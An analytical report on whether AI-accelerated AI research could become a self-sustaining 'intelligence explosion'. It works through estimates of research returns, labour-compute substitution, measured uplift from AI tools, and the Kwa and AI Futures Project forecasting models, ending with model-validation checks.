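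Both methods need an assumption about how luck affects research, and a poor one can bias the estimates. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, improved in small steps from 2013 but jumped in strength in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. If the statistical model allows only small random fluctuations, part of that jump will shift the estimates of λ and β. Erdil and colleagues therefore use models that allow sudden jumps. They also find that the estimates change substantially depending on whether luck is independent for each unit of research or shared by all research done at the same time.

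Choosing what to count as research effort is harder. For chess programs, a modeller could count only the people working on the best engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrow group usually grows faster, because it starts from a smaller base, so using it gives a lower estimated return. The data often can't show which measure is better. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort fits significantly better than a model in which λ is zero, meaning that the amount of research has no effect on progress. That is implausible, so the result shows how little information the data contain.

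Epoch AI applied these methods to several kinds of software, and Forethought reports the central estimates.

| Software | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Forethought gives the most weight to the estimate for image recognition, which has a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. That range reflects only statistical uncertainty, and would be wider if the number of researchers in the field, which Epoch AI used as the input, were a poor measure of research effort. The estimate is also for training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can support depends directly on how efficiently the AIs run. Preliminary internal work at Epoch AI suggested that the return for language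 models was at least as high.

As a check, Forethought also makes a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which implies a return of about 4. This is weak evidence, as Forethought acknowledges. Most programmers do not invent algorithms, and improvement varied widely around the median, with close to half of the classes barely improving.

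Forethought then raises the estimate to account for two kinds of progress that studies of training efficiency miss. The first is improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as better prompting or faster ways to run a model. The second is new abilities that do not appear as efficiency gains. Forethought thinks each could raise the return by up to a factor of two, which leads to a best guess of about 1 to 4. These factors are judgements, and they are less secure than the base estimate because a modeller who counts gains from more kinds of work must also count the people who did that work.

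Forethought's range of 1 to 4 is based on a period when compute was growing. To allow for fixed compute, Forethought lowers the range to 0.5–2. So although it concludes that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown, its estimate for a software-only loop is centered on the threshold of 1 on a logarithmic scale. Forethought considers an explosion "at least decently likely" and warns against confidence either way.

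### Counting experiment compute

Studies that measure research effort by the number of researchers attribute all the progress to those researchers, including any that came from extra compute for experiments. Suppose that algorithms become twice as efficient every year, while the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold and their experiment compute grows fourfold. Counting only researchers gives a return of ln 2 / ln 1.6, or about 1.5. If experiment compute takes half of the research budget, effort grows at the average of the two logarithmic rates, about 2.5-fold a year, and the return falls to about 0.75.

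A software-only loop needs one more correction, because AI adds labour while experiment compute stays fixed. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, the modeller multiplies the return by labour's share of the research budget. In the example this gives about 0.37, a quarter of the original 1.5. The estimate falls this far because a count of researchers leaves out both the past growth of compute and the fact that compute doesn't grow in the loop.

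Budget shares can serve as weights because a laboratory that minimizes its costs moves money to whichever input yields more research per dollar, until the last dollar spent on each yields the same amount. If a laboratory misjudges what its researchers or chips contribute, the shares will reflect that mistake. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' pay, but no data series shows how the shares of the full research budget have changed.

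The weights on staff and compute matter less when the two grow at similar rates. If staff triple, experiment compute grows 3.3-fold and efficiency triples, the return is between 0.92 and 1.0 whatever the weights. But if staff grow only 1.6-fold, as one estimate suggests they did at OpenAI, and compute and efficiency grow as before, the return ranges from 0.92 with all the weight on compute to 2.3 with all the weight on staff.

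Cunningham and colleagues also propose measuring research effort as total research spending, adjusted for changes in input prices. If spending triples while wages rise 10% and compute gets 30% cheaper, and each makes up half the budget, research effort has grown about 3.4-fold. No standard price index fits AI research, though, because compute keeps getting cheaper while wages do not fall. Erdil and colleagues add that heavy spending can push up wages, and that a company's next hire may be less productive than its average researcher.

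### Can labour replace compute?

If a loop multiplies labour by hundreds, the modeller needs the elasticity of substitution, σ, as well as budget shares. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If computation can easily replace people, laboratories should have responded by using far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore used 27 yearly observations to measure how compute per employee rose with the ratio of wages to the price of computation. They estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour and compute would be good substitutes, since a laboratory would use six times as much compute per employee when the relative price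 of labour doubled.

Whitfill and Wu's second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. It therefore measures the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs have grown so much that each of these experiments has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computation has become cheaper. This specification gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

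The two results have opposite implications for a software-only explosion. If σ is above one, cheap AI labour can eventually make up for fixed compute, and an explosion requires λ/β to exceed one. If σ is below one, fixed compute caps research effort, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find. A constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A return to research of 3 would therefore make an explosion possible if σ is above one, but not if it is below one.

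Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two specifications. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ. The second has a serious data problem because Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute. They assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the regression reduces algebraically to estimating how headcount changed with relative wages at a given level of training compute. It contains no separate information about experiments. The ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in the same year. An error in the ratio would do no harm if the true ratio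 were constant, but changes in it over time could bias both results.

Even if the second specification is right, small experiments might loosen the limit. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments does not change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers became steadily better at extrapolating, each chip would yield a larger number of useful experiments.

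Evidence from other fields suggests that research inputs are complements, though weaker ones than the second specification implies. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between research labour and research capital in the United States from 1968 to 2019. At those values, with equal weights and fixed capital, unlimited labour could raise research effort by at most a factor of 5 to 16, compared with a factor of 2 at the σ of 0.5 used earlier in this report. However, research capital in the whole economy is a much broader category than experiment compute. The study also measures output by patent applications, which Erdil and colleagues distrust because the number of applications also depends on patent law.

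### Series that rose together

All these studies struggle to separate the effects of staff, compute and algorithmic efficiency, because the three have risen together. If researchers and experiment compute both triple every year, research effort triples too, however the model divides the weight between them. The separate values of λ and β are just as hard to estimate. As long as effort and efficiency both triple every year, λ = β = 0.6 fits as well as λ = β = 0.2. But if research effort suddenly grew 100-fold, progress would speed up about 16-fold in the first case and 2.5-fold in the second.

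Only departures from the common trend can distinguish these possibilities, such as a year in which a laboratory hired many people but could not get chips. These departures have been small, and because headcounts are estimated and compute is partly guessed, an apparent departure may be a measurement error, so more years of similar data would add little.

Research effort can also be both a cause and a result of progress. A laboratory that makes good progress attracts investors, then hires more people and buys more chips. Its research effort and results rise together even if the extra effort contributed little. Whitfill and Wu list this among the limitations of their study, along with the small number of companies.

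### Varying labour and compute on purpose

Experiments could avoid the problem by changing one input while holding the other fixed. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill call for experiments in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the essay, suggest that a laboratory give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute.

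An experiment could give teams six weeks to reduce the compute needed to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy. Some teams would get the standard number of researchers and chips, some ten times the researchers, some ten times the chips and some ten times both. If the teams with ten times both made four times the standard progress, λ would be about 0.6. The teams with ten times the researchers but the standard number of chips would show how well labour replaces compute. With that λ and equal weights on labour and compute, these teams would make 2.0 times the standard progress under Cobb-Douglas and 1.4 times if σ is 0.5.

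The test only works if the inputs vary this much. With only twice as many researchers, the two functions predict 1.23 and 1.19 times the standard progress, a gap that ordinary differences between teams would hide. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers could give rough values for λ and the weights, but for the same reason they would help little in estimating σ unless the survey also covered much larger changes.

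A six-week comparison does not measure β, because all the teams start from the same point. To estimate it, a laboratory could give some teams an older version of the training code. If the newer code is four times as efficient and the teams that start with it improve it half as fast in percentage terms, β is 0.5. The teams with the older code must not know about the later improvements. This is hard to arrange, because people who follow the field may have heard of them and the training data of AI models may describe them.

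Full-scale trials with human researchers would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. This would measure how well AI agents work in large numbers, which a software-only loop depends on, but results from today's agents may not apply to the more capable ones that would run such a loop. Trammell's proposed test with growing groups of agents, described earlier, could show whether λ falls as their number rises, provided the researchers also control how much compute each group has for experiments.

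A METR study from July 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues summarize, comes close to this kind of experiment. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which programmers compete for the fastest training time. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, according to interviews, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and METR combined the cost of running the agents with the cost of their experiments. Finding out which of the two limited progress would require repeating the study with a separate budget for each.

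## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

The return to research describes only the step from research effort to better algorithms. To close the loop, a modeller also has to estimate how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the hardest part of their condition to measure, and they found almost no direct evidence on it. Most studies instead measure uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the output of researchers or engineers.

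### From uplift to research effort

Uplift figures usually overstate the gain in research effort because they cover only part of the work. Suppose an engineer spends half the day coding, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. A day's work then takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of a day, so the engineer's output rises 1.6-fold. If labour and experiment compute each make up half the research budget, and compute stays the same, research effort rises by the square root of 1.6, or about 1.26-fold. With λ = 0.6, algorithms then improve about 15% faster.

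Two estimates by Ryan Greenblatt show a similar gap. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, cites his private estimate that AI multiplies the output of AI research labour by 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The estimates are compatible if 1% more labour makes progress a quarter to half a percent faster.

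### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds one. They set the return to research at 1 and the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency at 6.5, which is their figure for the ECI points gained per e-fold increase in training compute. The third number, the elasticity of research effort to capability, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Because they measure capability in ECI points, each additional point must raise research effort by at least about 15%.

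When algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, it grows by 1.1 e-folds, which adds about 7.1 ECI points. Research effort must also grow by 1.1 e-folds to produce that gain. For the loop to sustain itself, the 7.1 points must therefore raise research effort by 1.1 e-folds, so the threshold is 0.15 e-folds per ECI point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

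Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the actual gain, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that the uplift was then about 1, meaning no effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. Research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points to meet the threshold.

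The estimate of 9% per point is probably too high. It relies on engineers' own estimates of their productivity, and it treats a gain in labour as an equal gain in research effort. If labour makes up half of research effort, the same fourfold uplift gives only 4.3% per point. The calculation also mixes two models, since the engineers were describing Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

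The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research effort triples, as one estimate in the previous section implies, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The reported 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the 4.3% would not. At the other extreme, a return of 0.37 raises the threshold to 42%.

Whether lowering the slope from 6.5 raises or lowers the threshold depends on whether the return is held fixed. If the return stays at 1, reducing the slope to 3.5 raises the threshold to 29%. But a modeller who infers algorithmic progress as a residual cannot keep the return fixed, because a lower slope means that compute explains less of the rise in the ECI and algorithms explain more. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold and research effort triples, the same reduction in slope lowers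 the threshold from 26% to 13%. A modeller should therefore take the slope and the return from the same data where possible.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the missing elasticity from budgets. They write effective AI labour as C^γ · K, where *C* is capability, *K* is the compute that runs AI researchers, and γ measures how far a better model can replace additional copies. If laboratories spend efficiently, the elasticity equals γ multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Older Epoch AI estimates imply that γ is about 0.15 to 0.3, so one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. At 0.3, a laboratory would meet the 15% threshold by spending about half of its research budget on AI labour, while at 0.15 it would fall just short even if it spent the whole budget.

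No laboratory has published this share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. A share of 5% would give an elasticity of about 1%, compared with 9% from the engineers' survey. The budget method could underestimate the elasticity if laboratories have not yet adjusted their spending to what AI can do, and its γ combines results from two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. Still, the two estimates differ about ninefold, which is a good reason not to rely on either method.

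### Trials, surveys and counts of code

Randomized trials provide the best evidence of cause and effect. A METR trial in 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. The AI Futures Project cites another METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these numbers were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Trials also take months, and by the time they finish, developers have started using better models.

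Surveys can cover newer models and the laboratories' own staff, but the answers are much less reliable. In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Part of this difference may be real, since Anthropic's staff have early access to the company's models and use them heavily, but they may also be more enthusiastic about those models.

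By October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model were reporting an average gain of about 12-fold in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR, which was reviewing Anthropic's internal data, considered the polls very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated the acceleration in the company's models at about twofold.

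Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reports that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the company's code in May 2026, up from a "low single-digits" percentage before Claude Code. But AI may write longer code than a person would, or code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing, so the number of useful experiments could have risen much less than eightfold.

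Developers have also begun to publish measures of how much research AI does with and without help. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam discusses two in a September 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion. According to OpenAI's internal data, its models completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, without human intervention. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes. METR's corresponding figure for Mythos Preview was three hours. Naam therefore argues that real research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, though he acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ.

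Anthropic's index classifies work by AI's role in it. Naam reports that Anthropic's models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of research and development tasks but complete none autonomously. According to Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

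None of these shares translates directly into uplift. If AI did 26% of the tasks entirely and people could give all their time to the rest, the uplift would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35. With the 90% figure, the same formula would give 10. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and "collaborates on" could mean almost any amount of help. The OpenAI measure could instead understate uplift, because an assistant that works for only a quarter of an hour before needing correction can still save its user a great deal of time.

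Evidence also suggests that AI is better at some parts of research than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally outperform people on optimization problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. When Anthropic compared decisions in AI research, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. These comparisons matter for forecasting because a weakness in one necessary kind of work can limit the benefit of being good at the others.

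The calibration requires a trial that varies AI capability, rather than one that compares AI with no AI. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers to different generations of its models and measure how much they achieve. A one-point difference in ECI would probably have too small an effect to detect. A five-point difference would have an effect about five times larger on a logarithmic scale, so the trial would need only about one twenty-fifth as many tasks for the same statistical precision.

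### Why Naam finds a larger gap

Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 15% and 9% imply that it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Both estimates concern the strength of the feedback, and neither denies that AI already helps improve AI. Claims about "recursive self-improvement" may not be directly comparable, because some writers use the term for any such feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, as METR (2026) points out.

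The difference between the estimates is no larger than the uncertainty about uplift. The table combines Cunningham and colleagues' return of 1 and slope of 6.5 with other assumptions. Each entry is the factor by which the loop would have to strengthen to become self-sustaining.

| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | Labour is all of research effort | Labour is half | Labour is one third |
|---|---|---|---|
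| 4 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 11 |
| 1.4 | 7.3 | 15 | 22 |

Cunningham and colleagues' comparison corresponds to the top left entry, which they regard as generous to AI. If the uplift is twofold instead of fourfold and labour gets half the weight, the same equation gives a gap of about 7, in the middle of Naam's range.

Naam is also more pessimistic about what later gains in capability will bring. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes his reasons, which include diminishing returns to research, the growing need for compute and money, and the absence of any sign of acceleration in September. Adding diminishing returns to a model as a separate factor would count them twice, since the return to research already includes them.

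A higher return would narrow the gap in every case. With a return of 2.1, all the entries fall by slightly more than half, and the top left one drops below one, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. Naam's range more plausibly describes the 16 points that Cunningham and colleagues studied than 1.8 does, because labour is clearly only part of research effort. But that range describes an average over more than a year, and the loop may have been strengthening throughout.

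### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Simulation models go further by letting uplift change as AI improves. Thomas Kwa describes one of the simplest in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E))

*S* is algorithmic efficiency, written as *A* in the Jones equation, and S′ is its rate of increase. *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can automate. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, *E* is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation responds to effective compute.

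The term 1/(1 − f) is the uplift. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when AI can do half the tasks, the same staff can put twice as much labour into each remaining one. An *f* of 0.75 gives an uplift of 4, and an *f* of 0.99 gives 100. The formula is again Amdahl's law, since Kwa assumes that AI is fast enough never to delay automated tasks and that extra work on those tasks cannot make up for slow work on the others.

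Kwa describes the values below as basically educated guesses, based on other models and on asking people. The program picks values at random from within the ranges, and values near the middle are more likely.

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks AI could automate in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
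| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

To see how these produce a date, suppose AI can automate half the tasks at the beginning of 2026. Reaching 99% requires effective compute to grow by ln 99 / v, or 4.6/v e-folds. With algorithms improving fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or 2.56 e-folds. At that rate, reaching 99% takes 2.7 years if 1/v is 1.5 and 7.5 years if it is 4.2. In the actual simulation, automation also speeds up research, while progress slows as ideas run out and compute grows more slowly.

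The note's summary gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032, but a later passage gives mid-2032. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work and puts little weight on the exact date, which depends most on β and *v*. By 2035, research output in most runs is 300 to 3,000 times higher. Compute contributes more to this increase than labour because labour's exponent, α, is small. With α at 0.21, roughly the middle of its range, a hundredfold uplift in labour makes research only about 2.6 times as fast.

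This makes the loop weaker than the dramatic results suggest. If human labour and compute stopped growing when automation was nearly complete, the growth rate of *S* would be proportional to S^(αv−β), so growth would accelerate only if αv exceeded β. Within Kwa's ranges, it never does, because αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. At the midpoints, the loop would have to be about nine times stronger for growth to accelerate, a factor within Naam's range. This supports Naam only weakly, given where the inputs come from, but the calculation shows that AI could take over 99% of research tasks without making progress self-sustaining.

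Kwa deliberately made some of these assumptions conservative. In the model, AI never automates the last task, and coding is not separated from the ability to choose good research directions. If AI became far better than people at choosing what to investigate, progress could be much faster than in any of the simulations.

### The AI Futures Model

Kwa simplified a larger, 33-parameter model from the AI Futures Project. The larger model's first stage covers the automation of coding and ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading developer would choose over its human software engineers. Later stages cover the development of AI that surpasses the best human researchers, and then of superintelligence.

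In the coding stage, people and AI agents together produce coding labour. As in Kwa's model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, but here the curve levels off at 105% instead of 100% so that AI can take over the last coding task at a finite level of capability. With a limit of 100%, some important tasks would always need people, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic. Kwa finds the figure of 105% somewhat arbitrary.

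The larger model is less strict than Kwa's about bottlenecks between coding tasks. It allows work on one task to substitute slightly for work on another, with an elasticity of substitution of about one third. Automated tasks can still cause delays, because AI agents begin only somewhat faster than human coders and speed up over time. The larger model is stricter about bottlenecks between coding labour and experiment compute, which it treats as mild complements with an elasticity of about 0.87, whereas Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas function. Kwa thinks this last difference changes the results little, because the ratio of labour to compute does not move very far in the relevant period.

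Research taste, the ability to judge which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing, matters most after the coding stage. A laboratory with better taste learns more from the same chips, so taste can partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute in a way that more coders could not. The model includes parameters for how quickly AI's taste improves with capability and for how much more effective the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's. In Kwa's account, this part of the model needs another six or so parameters.

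The evidence for those parameters is thin. In August 2026, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised his median for how fast AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and his median for the advantage of top researchers from 3.7-fold to 4-fold. He did so after seeing early results from an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Such tasks may not capture much of taste, since the value of a research direction often becomes clear only years later.

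The takeoff stage covers what happens once AI does the coding. Early versions applied software improvements immediately, but the August version simulates the leading developer's training runs, because many improvements take effect only in a newly trained model. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and reduces the chance of a very fast one. The model does not include AI speeding up chip design or production. That speedup would shorten the slower takeoffs, so Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, caps the length of takeoff in many of his simulations. He also sets a minimum length of six months in a quarter of them, to allow for delays that the model may have missed.

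The August version also corrects the baseline, which had rested on a simplifying assumption that progress in 2026 was as fast as it would have been with human researchers alone. If AI is already speeding up research, effective compute is growing faster than that assumption implies. The old method would therefore have attributed too much of the observed capability gain to each unit of effective compute and forecast the Automated Coder too early. Any modeller who calibrates on recent data has to make a similar correction, and its size depends on the uplift estimate.

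### Anchoring the model to uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The AI Futures Project originally based this estimate on METR's time horizon, by assuming that an Automated Coder would have a horizon of a particular length. It now says this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to replacing all coders, or whether any finite one does, and the forecast is highly sensitive to how the horizon grows before it reaches the assumed length.

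The August 2026 update added two alternatives to time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. The forecasters give the most weight to uplift because an Automated Coder's uplift is easier to guess than its time horizon. They assume as a first approximation that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means that AI has no effect, so an increase from 1.1 to 1.2 doubles AI's contribution.

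A simple version of the method needs only the current uplift, the time it takes uplift minus one to double, and the uplift of an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, uses medians of 2, 5 months and 20, respectively. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. If the current uplift were 4 and the other values stayed the same, the date would be about September 2027. If it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers something like a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030.

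The doubling time comes largely from two surveys of Anthropic's staff. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, seven months later, 4 with Mythos Preview. Uplift minus one rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend in capability, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

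He argues that exaggeration by staff would affect the doubling time only if it had grown between the surveys. That is right if they exaggerate AI's contribution by a constant factor, but the surveys also measured different things. The 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. Because the starting contribution is so small, a modest error in it changes the doubling time a lot. If the original uplift had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the uncorrected doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of 2.

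In the full model, the forecasters set the current uplift and its doubling time, and the program finds the automation curve that matches both. That curve determines the capability needed for an Automated Coder. Uplift grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as the last human tasks are automated. The median uplift at the Automated Coder milestone is 32. Kokotajlo uses 20 in the simple version because AI may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

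Kwa's equations imply the same exponential rule. In his model, uplift minus one equals f/(1 − f), which is (C·S/E)^v, so it grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. At his growth rates for January 2026, his range for 1/v gives a doubling time of 5 to 14 months, which puts Kokotajlo's 5 months at the fast end. Kokotajlo's fast doubling time and less demanding milestone together explain much of the difference between his date of 2028 and Kwa's of 2032. Kwa's 99% automation means an uplift of 100 across all research tasks, while Kokotajlo's Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20 in coding alone.

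The revenue anchor assumes that the leading AI company's annualized revenue rises exponentially with the ECI. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have on reaching the Automated Coder, then read off the corresponding ECI score. They expect revenue growth to slow to 5- to 7-fold a year, so another tenfold increase would take 1.2 to 1.4 years. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on how much compute a company devotes to customers and on its profit margins, neither of which is strong evidence of whether AI can replace programmers.

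All three anchors give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if independent teams had reached it, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for each method and all three methods depend on the same projections of compute and research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing values, but Lifland saw the simplified uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

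If its doubling time stays constant, the uplift trend remains below the 15% threshold. The AI Futures Project puts the ECI's rise at 15 points a year, so a five-month doubling takes 6.25 points. While uplift rises from 2 to 3, coding labour gains about 6.5% per ECI point. The gain per point increases later but never exceeds about 11%, and the gain in research effort is smaller. On this trend, AI could reach an uplift of 20 in 2028 without meeting Cunningham and colleagues' condition at a return of 1. The calculation stops applying once AI can do all the work, because the supply of research labour then depends on compute and algorithms instead of the number of people AI assists.

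## Checking the model's structure and sensitivity

Because a model can match past data for the wrong reasons, system dynamics modellers check its structure before they compare its output with data. *Model Validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) describes the aim as "right behavior for the right reasons". If one equation contradicts a known causal relationship, the model fails even if its curves fit. Both that paper and Barlas's later article, *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996), divide testing into three stages. The modeller first examines the equations without running them, then runs the model under conditions likely to expose a faulty structure, and only then measures how well it reproduces historical patterns. A model that fails either of the first two stages needs different equations, because changing a parameter until the symptom disappears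 doesn't repair the structure.

Most of the tests come from a 1980 paper by Forrester and Peter Senge. Sterman lists 17 of them in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (1983), with the question each one answers. In *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* (2006), Zagonel and Corbet of Sandia National Laboratories quote a leading modeller who worried that the list is so daunting that many people use none of it. They also cite a study that compared the tests by cost and benefit. It rated sensitivity analysis, a popular test, below checks of structure, units and boundary, but the ratings were partly subjective.

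### Units and parameters

Both sides of an equation must have the same units. In Kwa's research equation from the previous section, the left side is a rate per year, while the right side multiplies powers of human labour and compute. The units match only if the modeller adds a constant whose units combine people, chips and years. Barlas rejects such constants unless they mean something in real life. Dividing every input by its January 2026 value solves the problem, because the constant then becomes the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency at that date, which Kwa puts at fivefold a year.

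A modeller can also change an arbitrary unit and see whether any conclusion changes. Suppose Epoch AI doubled the number of ECI points between any two models. Each point would then raise the logarithm of research effort by half as much, but each e-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency would add twice as many points. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration would stay the same, as it should.

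The length of the model's time step is another arbitrary choice. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, a program that applies the continuous growth rate of 0.69 once a year gives a 194-fold gain after ten years instead of 1,024-fold. Halving the step and running the model again reveals the error. This check matters most when growth accelerates, because a step that is short enough at the start may be too long later.

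Each parameter should also correspond to something measurable. Sterman recommends estimating parameters from evidence, such as interviews and engineering data, that is more detailed than the curves the model has to explain. Kwa's *v*, which sets how quickly AI takes over tasks as effective compute grows, suits this approach. To estimate it, Kwa suggests in the note for METR giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones, or listing what AI automates each year.

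The time horizon AI would need to qualify as an Automated Coder is much harder to estimate. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether AI would need a 100-year horizon, which is 1,200 times as long.

### Extreme conditions

A system's behavior is often easier to predict under extreme conditions than under normal ones. Nobody knows how much research a laboratory would lose with 20% fewer chips, but with no chips it could not train a model at all. An equation that still showed AI progress at zero compute would therefore be wrong.

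The forecasters disagree about the opposite extreme, unlimited compute with a fixed number of researchers. Under the Cobb-Douglas function Kwa uses, research effort would become infinite. Kwa recalls that Lifland treated labour and compute as mild complements because he found this implausible. The table compares the two functions, using the AI Futures Model's median substitution parameter, ρ = −0.15, and illustrative equal weights on labour and compute.

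| Increase in compute, with labour fixed | Research effort, Cobb-Douglas | Research effort, mild complements |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6.8 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 | 46 |
| Unlimited | Infinite | 102 |

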